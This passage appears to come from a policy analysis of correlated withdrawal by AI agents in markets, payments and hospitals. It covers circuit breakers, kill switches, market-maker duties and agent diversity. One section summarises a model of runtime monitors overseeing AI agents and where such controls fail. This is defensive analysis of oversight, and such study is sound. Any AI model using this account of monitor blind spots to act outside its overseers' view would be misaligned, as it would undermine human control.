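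Sharing software also made the cars easier to fix, because Waymo could send an update to the whole fleet. Solar plants were harder to fix. One manufacturer told NERC that about 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or possibly replacement before they could keep supplying current at low voltage, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business. AI agents that different organisations build on one model would probably be harder to fix than the cars but easier than the solar plants. The provider could change the model for everyone within days, but each organisation would have to find and change its own thresholds.

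## Circuit breakers: how they work and when a halt helps

Changing the thresholds inside thousands of separately owned agents could take a long time, so regulators also want a control that works during the crisis itself. Stock markets have used one since the crash of 1987. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or limits activity once some measurement passes a set trigger. (The name also refers to a software pattern, in which a program temporarily stops calling a service that keeps failing, and to a training technique that interrupts a language model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful.)

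### From market-wide halts to kill switches

American exchanges stop all trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

A separate rule, called limit up–limit down, covers individual securities. The exchanges calculate a share's average price over the previous five minutes and set a band around it, and nobody can trade outside that band. For large companies, the band is usually 5% on either side, so a share with an average price of $100 can't trade below $95 or above $105. The band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

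Regulators introduced these price bands after May 2010, when some shares sold for a penny. They can miss a more gradual crash, as they did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

Most European exchanges rely on volatility auctions instead. If the next trade in a share would be priced too far from recent trades, the exchange suspends ordinary trading for a few minutes, collects orders, and then makes all the trades at one price. The auction often ends at a random moment so that nobody can time a last-second order.

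South Korea has an unusual rule for automated traders, known there as a sidecar. If futures on its main share index stay down at least 5% for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes while other trading continues (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). The country also has a conventional market-wide halt (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026).

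A kill switch shuts off a particular agent, firm or class of agents. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. The standard example of why they need this is Knight Capital, an American market maker. In August 2012 it lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes when faulty software sent unintended orders.

| Rule | Trigger | What stops | For how long |
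|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | Index down 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m., or 20% at any time | All trading in shares | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% |
| US price band | Price at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | Trading in one security | Five minutes |
| European volatility auction | Next trade too far from recent prices | Ordinary trading in one security | Usually a few minutes |
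| Korean sidecar | Index futures down 5% for a minute | Program trading | Five minutes |
| Korean market-wide halt | Index down 8%, 15% or 20% | All trading in shares | 20 minutes and then a 10-minute auction, or the rest of the day at 20% |
| Kill switch | A firm's own limit or a person's decision | One firm or program | Until someone restarts it |

A kill switch suited Knight's problem, a program doing the wrong thing. But using one on a market maker also removes its bids. If many firms set their kill switches to trigger at the same level of volatility, they will withdraw from the market together.

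### Halting a market that has no buyers

Whether a halt helps with correlated withdrawal depends on what happens during the halt, though stopping activity seems an odd treatment when activity has already stopped. The easiest example to follow is the seller of 1,000 shares from the first order book in this history of market making.

After the market makers cancelled their bids, the remaining bids were for 100 shares at $99.98, 200 at $99.50, 300 at $98.00 and 400 at $95.00. Selling into those bids raised $97,298. Suppose instead that the exchange pauses trading and holds an auction, in which everyone trades at the same price. If no new buyers arrive, the highest price at which the seller can sell all 1,000 shares is $95.00. The seller then gets $95,000, which is $2,298 less than without the halt.

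If bids for another 700 shares at $99.60 arrive during the pause, bids at $99.50 or more total 1,000 shares. The whole order then sells at $99.50 and raises $99,500. The pause helps only because it gives buyers time to come back.

### Do buyers return, or do sellers rush?

*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) explains why buyers might need a pause before they return. Some investors would buy a share worth $100 at $90. In a crash, however, the price may move a long way after they send an order and before it is filled, so they can't tell what they will pay. Many stay away, and the price falls further. A halt lets the exchange publish how much people want to sell and at roughly what price, which makes it safer to buy.

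Greenwald and Stein were writing about the market of 1987, when investors could wait a long time to learn what had happened to an order. Today a buyer can send an order with a maximum price and get an answer almost instantly. But the firms that stopped quoting one afternoon in May 2010 weren't sure whether prices were real or whether their trades would stand, and a pause gives people time to check both. The E-mini's five-second halt that afternoon fits this theory, though five seconds is too short for people to check much.

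The argument against circuit breakers is that people trade before a halt to avoid being trapped by it. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed that this can make prices more volatile. Suppose a fund plans to sell half its shares now and half this afternoon. Selling the second half now would push the price down and cost an extra $0.60 a share. Being stuck with those shares until tomorrow would cost $3.00 a share. The fund should sell everything now if it thinks the chance of a halt that lasts the rest of the day is above 0.60/3.00, or 20%.

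On a calm day the chance of a halt is close to zero, so the fund waits. When the index nears the trigger, the chance may pass 20%, and the fund sells. Its sale pushes the index closer to the trigger and gives the next fund more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. It should be weaker for a 15-minute halt than for one that closes the market until the next day, because a short wait costs the fund much less.

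Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a magnet effect that works through borrowing. Their model has two traders, an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist normally borrows to buy more shares, but nobody wants to hold shares with borrowed money during a halt, when they can't sell. As a halt gets closer, the optimist cuts back and the pessimist's opinion increasingly sets the price. The price falls and becomes more volatile, so the market is more likely to reach the trigger than it would be without a breaker.

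According to a summary by 김 (2025), Chen and colleagues found that S&P 500 futures between April 2013 and December 2020 showed the main patterns their model predicts. In the model, a circuit breaker usually makes investors worse off overall but can make them better off if many of them are irrational speculators. Similarly, if the AI agents that dominate a market are badly mistaken, keeping them from trading for a while may be worth some extra volatility.

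### 24 August 2015: too many pauses

The price bands had their first severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower. The bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Markets Media quoted an estimate that over 1,000 of the pauses, or about 85%, were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of securities and trade like a single share.

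Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused at least once that day. In a sample of 926 funds, the quarter with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter whose order books had thinned the most were five times as likely to pause as the quarter whose books had thinned the least. So both heavy trading and missing liquidity contributed, though the public data couldn't identify which traders had withdrawn. Most of the funds that paused did so in the first 15 minutes of trading, even though the price bands were then twice their normal width.

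The ETFs' market makers had trouble valuing the funds because the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards kept nearly half of the shares that the ETFs held from trading at the opening. If half of a fund's holdings are down 6% and the other half haven't opened and could be anywhere from unchanged to down 12%, the fund is worth between 3% and 9% less than yesterday. A cautious market maker will bid 9% below yesterday's price or not bid at all.

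Delaying the opening of a share can be sensible when buyers are scarce. In this case it also removed the prices that market makers needed in another part of the market, which gave them a reason to withdraw. Compliance Week (2016) also blames inconsistencies in when and how the exchanges responded. Halting an AI agent could similarly disrupt others that rely on it. For example, halting an agent that supplies credit scores could force every lending agent that uses those scores to stop.

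### Four days in China and four halts in America

China introduced a market-wide breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% early in the afternoon, and down 7% within minutes of reopening. On 7 January it was down 5% about 12 minutes after the market opened, and down 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days, and said there had been a magnet effect.

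The design of China's 2016 circuit breaker probably encouraged a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. After the first halt, the index had to fall only another 2.1% to end trading for the day. An American index that has just fallen 7% must lose a further 6.5% to reach the next halt, which lasts only 15 minutes. The second drop was fast on both days the Chinese breaker tripped, as the theory predicts, but two days in an already falling market can't prove that the breaker sped up the selling.

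American exchanges had used their market-wide halt only once before 2020, in October 1997, according to *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a guide from the broker Moomoo. They then used it four times in ten days. On 9 March 2020, the index was down 7% less than five minutes after trading began, Morris (2020) reported in *Wall Street circuit breakers*.

| Halt | Time of the halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
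|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March 2020 | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

These halts went much better than China's, in that the market never reached the 13% trigger, but that doesn't show that they calmed anyone. Prices kept falling after the first three, and most days on which shares drop 7% would presumably end without a 13% fall even without a halt. The magnet effect can't explain much of the falls on those three mornings, because overnight news sent the index down 7% almost as soon as the market opened.

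Comparing paused shares with similar shares that didn't pause gives better evidence than studying a few famous days. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) makes such comparisons using Nasdaq order-book data. Hautsch and Horvath found that pauses tended to break price trends and helped the market find an appropriate price, but that volatility and spreads increased afterwards. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause.

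Wider spreads make sense if market makers learn from trades, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model, because a pause leaves them with no recent trades to learn from. A pause can therefore protect someone who would otherwise have sold at an absurdly low price, while making trading more expensive for those who trade just after it. Market makers may also resume quoting before their spreads return to normal.

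### Stopping only the machines

By 6 November 2026, Korea's exchange had declared at least ten market-wide circuit-breaker halts that year, according to the count in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). As of mid-July, there had been only 13 in the country's history, seven of them in 2026, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026). In earlier years the market often rebounded the day after a halt, but several recent halts led to further losses.

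The sidecars are more relevant to AI agents because they remove only automated traders. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports 43 sidecars on the main market by the end of July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. Industry officials doubted that sidecars worked, since prices had often kept falling until the exchange halted all trading.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Fortune (2026) reported four market-wide halts in July, so there were at most ten by the end of that month. Most of the 43 sidecars therefore did not lead to one. But most 5% falls would stop short of 8% without a sidecar, and the 43 probably include some triggered by sharp rises. Finding out what sidecars do would require comparing days when futures fell just over 5% with days when they fell just under.

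New funds that use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily gains and losses of a single share began trading in Korea in May. AMRO, an organisation that monitors Asian economies, says they accounted for around 40% of the market's turnover on peak days. These funds have to sell after prices fall, so they may have made the swings worse whatever the exchange did.

Even a careful comparison would only show the average effect of removing all program traders. Some are selling and others are supplying bids, so pausing both could steady the market on one day and empty its order book on another.

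### Would a breaker for AI agents work?

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a new kind of circuit breaker or kill switch that could restrict or suspend all trading if malfunctioning AI caused a crash. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* is fair to describe this as something the Bank is exploring, but she didn't propose a particular rule. She suggested that simulations could help answer the question. The Bank is developing the simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

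Breeden asks about faulty models, such as agents that all sell because of the same mistake. Stopping all trading would give people time to find the fault. A switch that turned off only the AI agents would be riskier. If AI agents supplied most of the bids by then, the switch would itself cause a correlated withdrawal by removing all of them at once. Exchanges would also need to know which orders came from AI. India's exchange labels algorithmic orders, so this is possible in principle, but many trading systems combine an AI forecast with conventional code, and someone would have to decide which of these count as AI.

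In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) ask more generally what any control can achieve once agents are running. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives only their own preliminary views. In their model, monitors check an agent's behaviour at intervals and step in when they are confident something is wrong.

Monitors have to detect gradual problems early enough to act on them. In one example, a trading agent is drifting towards its borrowing limit and will reach it in 20 seconds. The monitors need about 35 readings to reliably distinguish the drift from noise. At ten readings a second, they detect it after about 3.5 seconds, which leaves about 16 seconds to act, but at one reading every 30 seconds, they need more than 17 minutes.

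Nagaraj and Lee then consider events that are instantaneous and irreversible, such as a completed payment. If these events occur at random at an average rate of Λ per day, the probability of at least one in T days is

1 − e^(−ΛT).

If events occur once per 1,000 days on average, the probability of at least one in 250 trading days is about 22%. They prove that this probability does not depend on how many monitors there are, how often the monitors look or how much authority they have. Only changing what the agent can do, such as removing its permission to make large payments, can lower the probability.

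The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its main assumption, which is that the rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent and not on anything the controls do while it is running. Under that assumption, no control can affect the rate, so none can affect the probability.

A trading halt doesn't fit this assumption, because nobody can complete a trade while the market is closed. Suppose that 80% of the irreversible trades we are worried about would happen in stressed periods, and that a breaker closes the market for half of that time. If traders don't make the same trades later, the expected number of these trades over 250 days falls by 40%, from 0.25 to 0.15, and the probability of at least one falls from 22% to 14%.

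Nagaraj and Lee anticipate part of this objection, replying that a halt helps only if it comes before the event, and that the controller learns of the event only when it happens. This is true if there is no warning, but in markets there are sometimes warning signs. In May 2010, the E-mini had lost more than half its bids by mid-afternoon, before the worst of the crash.

They also count a compulsory delay before a payment becomes final as prevention rather than runtime control, because it changes what the agent can do, and they might say the same of a halt. Under that definition, the theorem is correct but rules out much less than its wording suggests. It shows that reacting to an irreversible event is useless, but leaves open whether acting on an early warning can remove the opportunity for one.

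The theorem is also about harmful actions, which one can prevent by making them unavailable. An agent that withdraws does harm by failing to act, so taking more actions away from it makes the problem worse. Withdrawal is usually reversible, since the agent can start again, but its consequences may not be if a patient has died in the queue or a fund has gone bankrupt.

### Three conditions for a useful halt

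A rough calculation shows when halting a service makes sense. Suppose that a customer who is served while suppliers are missing loses L compared with normal service. A halt makes the customer wait, at a cost of w. With probability p, it brings back suppliers who would otherwise have stayed away, and the customer avoids the loss. Breakers also go off by mistake, so let q be the share of halts that happen when suppliers really have withdrawn. On average, the halt is worthwhile if

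q × p × L > w.

A halt is therefore likely to help if it meets three conditions:

- Pausing is harmless, or nearly so, for as long as the halt lasts.
- Suppliers return during the halt, and because of it.
- The trigger measures the withdrawal itself, and not just something that often accompanies it.

If p or q is zero, the halt can't help, however little harm it does. The calculation leaves out the magnet effect, which does harm before the halt begins.

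A stock market comes closest to meeting all three conditions. In the order-book example, the seller lost $2,682 because the market makers had left. If a five-minute wait costs the seller $50 and half of all halts are false alarms, the halt is worthwhile if it has at least a 4% chance of bringing the bids back. This low threshold helps explain why exchanges keep their breakers despite the mixed evidence. But a firm that has bought shares and sold futures as a hedge may lose heavily if only one of the two markets halts.

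Nobody knows whether AI market makers would return during a halt. Many firms require a person to restart a program after an automatic shutdown, so a five-minute halt helps only if the restart takes less than five minutes. An agent might also treat the halt as evidence of danger and stay away for longer, which would make p negative. The experiment with language models as market makers, which nobody has run, could easily test this by adding a halt to half of the simulated crashes.

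The trigger is the weakest part of the stock market's circuit breakers. Existing breakers measure prices, which fall both when buyers disappear and when there is bad news, so they can't distinguish the two. Measures of volatility have a similar weakness, as Aldridge's model showed. Exchanges could measure depth instead, but a depth trigger could halt a market that still works for small trades. In the government bond market in October 2014, depth fell to about a fifth of normal while people could still trade small amounts at ordinary spreads, and a halt would have stopped those trades. A depth trigger would also let a few large firms close the market by cancelling their orders.

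More measurements don't necessarily help. Nagaraj and Lee show that if monitors share a source of error, adding more of them improves their combined accuracy only up to a point. The same formula limits the benefit of adding market makers. If five monitors read the same data feed, a single fault in it can make them all miss a withdrawal or all report one that isn't happening.

In a payment system, whether a halt helps depends on the payment. Suppose that bank A owes bank B $100 million, B owes C the same amount, and C owes A the same amount. Each has only $20 million in cash and refuses to pay until it has been paid, so none of them pays. If the system holds these payments for a few minutes and settles them together, the debts cancel out and no bank needs any cash. Many systems for large payments already have a procedure like this. A short pause does little harm because the payments aren't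 due until the end of the day, and it solves the problem because no bank has to pay first.

A shopper at a till can't wait fifteen minutes to pay. If AI agents that check for fraud suddenly start declining good customers, halting card payments would only block the other customers too. Purchases by AI agents vary in how long they can wait. An hour's delay would rarely matter for an order placed by an agent told to "refill my fridge", one of Breeden's examples, but it would matter for a taxi fare. The number of payments would be a poor trigger for a halt, since it drops every night. The share of payments that fail, compared with the same hour on other days, is a better trigger, but it also rises during a real wave of fraud, when the agents are right to decline payments.

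A hospital fails the first two conditions. In the earlier example, each hospital's agent received 1,000 cases an hour, and an unfamiliar illness made it defer 600 of them to staff who could review only 100. In 15 minutes, 150 deferred cases arrived and staff reviewed 25, so the queue grew by 125. If someone halts the agent for those 15 minutes, all 250 cases go to the staff and the queue grows by 225. No supplier returns during the halt either, because the staff were there all along but are too few.

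The hospital can easily measure the withdrawal by counting the cases the agent defers. Unless the agent is also making dangerous mistakes in the cases it still decides, the count should trigger a pause in demand that can safely wait, rather than a halt of the agent. Suppose the hospital postpones 200 of the 600 deferred cases an hour because they aren't urgent, and cancels routine appointments so that doctors can review 300 cases an hour instead of 100. The queue of urgent cases then grows by 100 an hour, compared with 500 before, and the agent keeps working.

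## Keeping agents in service and staggering their exit

A halt gives suppliers time to come back. Other measures are meant to keep them from leaving, stagger their exits, or have others take over their work. These measures all cost something even on ordinary days, so it matters who pays for them.

### What a duty to quote achieves

The clearest evidence that duties work comes from one week in July 2015, when separate computer failures shut two American stock exchanges while the others stayed open. One failure removed voluntary liquidity providers, and the other, at the New York Stock Exchange, removed designated market makers. *Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) found that losing the voluntary providers did not affect liquidity, but losing the designated market makers reduced it across the whole market.

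The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) measures the New York effect. Around the start of the halt, the average spread on New York-listed shares rose 47%, from 0.183% of the price to 0.269%, and depth at the best prices fell 20%. For Nasdaq-listed shares, the spread rose 1.7% and depth fell 3%.

The effect is surprisingly large given that the designated firms had only mild obligations. Some of it may come from the loss of the exchange itself, including the investors' orders waiting there. A computer failure also gives nobody a reason to fear owning shares, so the week shows what designated market makers contribute in fairly ordinary conditions.

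*Do Designated Market Makers Facilitate Price Informativeness?* (2022) bases its comparison on a contract term that obliges designated market makers to supply more liquidity once trading volume crosses a set level. The extra participation helped prices reflect company earnings, especially when uncertainty was high, capital was tight and the market was falling. This is encouraging, but prices can reflect news well even when the market has very little depth for someone who has to sell.

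### Can a duty bind in the worst minutes?

Before the crash of May 2010, a market maker could meet its duty to quote prices with a stub quote, such as a bid of one cent, that it never expected anyone to accept. The SEC (2010) banned stub quotes starting that December. Market makers then had to keep their bids and offers within 8% of the best market price for larger companies' shares, or within 20% near the opening and the close, and within 30% for shares that the new trading pauses did not yet cover.

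In the order book described at the start, where the best bid was $99.99, a bid of $92.00 would satisfy the 8% rule. A seller would get far more than a cent, but less than the $95.00 paid for the last share after the market makers had left. The limit also falls with the market. If the $92.00 bid becomes the best one left and somebody sells to it, the next bid can be 8% lower. After five such steps, the price would have fallen by 34% without any market maker breaking the rule, although today's price bands would normally pause trading first.

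The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* (2017), which took effect in January 2018, requires an algorithmic firm that regularly makes a market to sign an agreement with the exchange. The firm must then quote competitive prices for at least half of each day's trading hours. On an exchange that is open for eight and a half hours, the firm can be away for more than four hours, much longer than the worst of the May 2010 crash, which lasted about 20 minutes.

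The duty also lapses in exceptional circumstances, including a faulty data feed, problems with capital or margin, and volatility extreme enough to trigger the exchange's safeguards in most of the securities concerned. Firms gave similar reasons for leaving the market in May 2010. A sufficiently widespread crisis therefore releases all firms from the duty at the same time.

The obligation still applies on moderately bad days. A scheduled economic announcement does not count as an exceptional circumstance, and presumably the broad falls in French shares in 2013, when designated market makers switched from buying to selling, would not count either. Bellia and colleagues note that none of those falls triggered the exchange's safeguards. The firms' contracts at the time offered no special reward for staying in the market under stress. The later European rules require exchanges to offer one for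 the main types of share and related products, and to treat the restart after a volatility halt as a stressed period. Because the 2013 data predate these rules, they can't show whether the reward is large enough.

A firm will compare the reward for staying, and any penalty for leaving, with what it expects to lose by staying. Suppose a market maker's contract gives it privileges worth $1 million a year, and it would lose two years of them by leaving during a crash. It has reason to stay through an hour in which it expects to lose $1.5 million, but not one in which it expects to lose $5 million. A $10 million fine would increase the loss it would accept to avoid leaving, but a firm with $4 million of capital can't bear a $5 million loss whatever the fine. Forcing such a firm to stay might remove it from the market permanently.

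A duty to quote therefore resembles insurance with a maximum payout. Other traders pay the premium through exchange fees or wider spreads on calm days, and the market maker covers losses up to a limit. Beyond that limit, someone with more capital or patience has to buy. Suppliers of AI agents would presumably also charge for a promise to keep a service running, and their cheapest contracts might not cover a hospital during an epidemic.

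### Ride-through rules for equipment

An inverter set to stay connected through a grid disturbance will do so for as long as its hardware can cope, whereas a market maker can choose to withdraw despite its obligations. In July 2025 the American energy regulator, FERC, approved a national ride-through rule for solar, wind and battery plants that connect through inverters. The rule, in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), covers brief pauses in output, like those during the Blue Cut fire, as well as full disconnections.

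Under the inverter rule, a plant may disconnect after more than four voltage deviations within ten seconds. The Virginia data centres disconnected after three drops in a minute. Judging only by the number of drops, equipment following the rule would have had to stay connected through all six drops, because they were spread over 82 seconds. The rule does not apply to data centres, but NERC has started a project to write standards for them, according to Mali (2026) in *Reliability Compliance Update*.

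The main dispute over the inverter rule was who should be exempt. Existing plants can avoid parts of it if their owners document that the hardware can't comply. The wind developer Ørsted objected that the rule could still delay or cancel projects under construction, leaving the grid with less power. Louisiana's utility regulator worried that the exemptions would undermine reliability. Both concerns are reasonable, because a strict rule can remove suppliers before any crisis begins and a lenient one leaves the old shared settings in place.

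Certain plants on high-voltage direct-current lines can absorb only a limited amount of surplus energy during a disturbance, because the device that absorbs it heats up. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali and Davis, 2026) describes a draft revision that would exempt these plants from the requirement about repeated disturbances. The revised rule passed its final ballot in August, according to *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026).

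The rule has also been slow to take effect. Its design requirements began to apply to plants on the main grid on 1 October 2026, and other plants have until January. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) tells owners that enforcement staff may use discretion, because there are too few qualified manufacturers and vendors to do the work in time. Under a WECC timeline, plants have until 2030 to comply fully in operation, more than 13 years after the fire.

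An AI version would need a similar range of conditions, such as up to three times the normal number of requests, but it should not force an agent to guess. In the hospital example, the agent was confident about 400 of its 1,000 cases an hour even during the surge. Staying in service could mean continuing to decide those 400 and sorting the other 600 by urgency for the staff. A provider that found a dangerous flaw would still need to be able to recall the model, just as a plant may disconnect to protect its hardware.

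### Different models or different thresholds

If agents withdraw together because they are too alike, making them more varied could help, depending on which part of them varies. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compares several ways to vary them in a simulated stock market where AI agents manage people's savings.

Kohli, an independent researcher, based the market on 33 years of returns from 20 large American companies. The agents hold 5% of it. Each agent predicts which shares will do well, and its predictions overlap with those of other agents, especially agents from the same provider. Automatic risk rules then adjust its client's holdings. Half of the agents sell when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. At the start, one provider serves 80.5% of clients, the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026.

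The main measure is how far the agents' own trading pushes the whole market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The table shows how this changes under each option.

| Change to the agents | Effect on the worst falls | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | About 0% | None measurable |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | Up to 12% larger | Much more trading, and clients up to 2.3% a year worse off after adjusting for risk |
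| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller | Lower trading costs |
| A cap on the agents' total trading once it passes a fifth of daily volume | 35% smaller | The cap applies on about 15% of days |
| Varied risk thresholds | 52% smaller | None measurable |
| Spread trades, the cap and varied thresholds together | 63% smaller | The cap applies on 0.7% of days |

Using more providers didn't help because the agents' views mostly move money between shares. An agent that prefers one company to another buys the first and sells the second, which has little effect on the market as a whole. A general fall requires many agents to sell everything at once. The risk rules make them do this, and those rules respond to the same market volatility whichever model formed the views.

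More providers don't even diversify the views very much. Kohli shows that a large number of agents have the same variety of views as

1/{(1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]}

independent investors. Here h is the share of variation that comes from each client's circumstances, c is the part of the remainder that all providers have in common, and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and takes c, 0.48, from Ross and colleagues' study of trading models. With today's dominant provider, H is 0.66 and the agents are equivalent to 2.0 independent investors. With ten equal providers, H is 0.1 and the number rises only to 3.1.

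Spreading agents across different providers does help when one provider fails. When Kohli fed false bad news to the agents of a dominant provider, the market fell by 1.05%. In a market with ten equal providers, feeding the same news to one provider's agents caused a fall of 0.19%. When the news reached every provider, both markets fell by between 1.2% and 1.3%.

Whether varied thresholds or slower trading worked better depended on the risk rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the thresholds reduced the worst falls by 65% and slower trading reduced them by 19%. When every agent sold after a set loss, slower trading reduced the worst falls by 34% and varying the thresholds reduced them by 8%, which could be chance. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the reverse. Slower trading can't hide a rise in volatility that comes from outside, but it softens the large sales that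 follow a loss. Varying the loss thresholds added little because clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reached them at different times.

The combination reduced the fall by 63%, less than the 76% expected if the three effects were independent (0.76 × 0.65 × 0.48 leaves about 24% of the original fall). Under the 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried, the reduction ranged from 59% to 70%. In a replay of the 2020 crash with agents holding 10% of the market, the combination cut the extra fall they caused from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, though the second figure is very uncertain.

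The agents in these results are rule-following programs that sell. They aren't language models, and they don't supply liquidity, so they can't withdraw it. A formula for how much a sale moves the price stands in for everyone else in the market, which leaves out arbitrageurs who might step in and market makers who might leave. The five-day measure may also overstate the benefit of slow selling. Kohli reports a 36% reduction when trades take ten days, but part of that selling falls outside any five-day window.

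### Staggering without a chain reaction

The result about thresholds probably carries over to withdrawal. Of the ten market makers whose volatility limits ran from 2.1% to 3.9% in steps of 0.2 points, four stop quoting if volatility reaches 2.8%. The complication is that each departure may raise volatility and push the next firm past its limit.

| Volatility added by each departure | Firms gone after an outside shock to 2.8% |
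|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 0.05 points | 5 |
| 0.1 points | 8 |
| 0.2 points | 10 |

If each departure adds g times the gap between limits, the number of firms that leave is roughly the initial number divided by 1 − g. If each departure adds 0.1 points, g is one half and twice the initial number leave. If each adds 0.2 points, g is 1 and departures continue until no firms are left. Kohli derives the same multiplier for selling that causes more selling. Limits that differ slightly will therefore delay a general exit only briefly, and regulators would need to know how much each exit disturbs the remaining firms before choosing the gaps.

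Staggering also causes some withdrawals on milder days. If all ten firms had a limit of 3%, none would leave at 2.8%, but with staggered limits, the firms with lower limits would. Spreading the limits makes small withdrawals more common and complete withdrawals rarer, which is usually worthwhile when customers can manage with six suppliers but not with none.

Staggered exit may be harder to accept outside finance. If regulators assigned hospitals different confidence thresholds, the same patient might get an immediate decision from the agent at one hospital and wait for a doctor at another. After a mistake, somebody would have to justify the difference. Hospitals could instead share one threshold for urgent cases and use different ones for routine cases, or differ in how quickly they switch to a more cautious setting.

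Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, argues for rules suited to each kind of agent behaviour instead of uniform limits on volatility or turnover. In a small simulation with cryptocurrency data, trading agents that followed the herd caused the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulative agents caused the fewest but longest. A uniform limit also gives every agent the same rule, which could lead them to withdraw together.

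### Spare capacity

The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than three and a half hours in July 2015. According to the SEC, investors still traded $87.3 billion of New York-listed shares that day, well within the normal range, because orders moved to other exchanges. For smaller companies, the other exchanges replaced all of the missing depth, but at wider spreads.

The exchange also had a backup site in Chicago. According to Markets Media's *NYSE Outage Draws Scrutiny*, it decided not to use the site because traders would have had to re-route their orders. The rival exchanges were a better fallback because traders already used them every day. Similarly, a hospital that sends a few cases a day to a second provider's agent will find out whether the connection works before it needs the agent as a fallback.

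The spare capacity needed depends on how concentrated the providers are. If a provider with a share s of all agents fails, the others must grow by s/(1 − s) to replace it. Replacing one of ten equal providers requires only 11% more capacity from the others. Replacing a provider with 40% of agents requires 67% more, and replacing one with 80.5% requires the others to serve about five times their usual number of customers. Diversity among providers therefore greatly reduces the spare capacity needed for backup, although it made no difference to general selling in Kohli's simulation.

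Human reserves have the same problem. Neighbouring hospitals could cover a surge at one of the 40, but if all of them had a surge, each would need six times its usual review staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. It would be more realistic to train people who have other jobs, let them practise on real cases, and use them during a surge only for urgent patients.

Another institution can sometimes take over the most basic functions. Under Sheltered Harbor, an American scheme, banks store a protected copy of customers' account data every night in a standard format, so that customers can regain basic services if a bank's own systems fail. An equivalent for AI agents would need a portable record of open cases, instructions and permissions. This would help little if the backup agent ran on the model that had just failed, or deferred the same cases as the original agent.

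### Testing many agents at once

Nobody can set sensible rules for keeping agents in service or staggering their exit without knowing how the agents behave as a group. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee the services those companies provide to financial firms.

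In its reply of 1 April, the Bank of England rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. It agreed that stress tests were valuable and said it was analysing AI scenarios and adding them to cyber and operational tests, but it did not promise a separate AI stress test for markets. The government had not yet designated any critical third parties, although officials were gathering evidence. The letter also mentions work in 2026 by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the G20 countries, on sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. Good practice at each institution is useful, but it would not reveal that they all planned to stop at the same moment.

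The Bank's simulations with Germany's central bank come closer. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will place language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. A project poster lists plans to identify what drives correlated behaviour, examine how it grows under stress and test interventions. The partners do not appear to have published results yet. Because the agents are portfolio managers, the project may reveal more about joint selling than about market makers that stop quoting.

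Such experiments are practical. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models traded books for employees in six offices. The researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected an agent's bargaining results more than its instructions did. Hansen and Lee's trading experiment suggested that instructions matter more than the model for herding, so a test probably has to vary both. Trading books also differs greatly from trading in a financial crisis, so the *Project Swap* results may not apply there.

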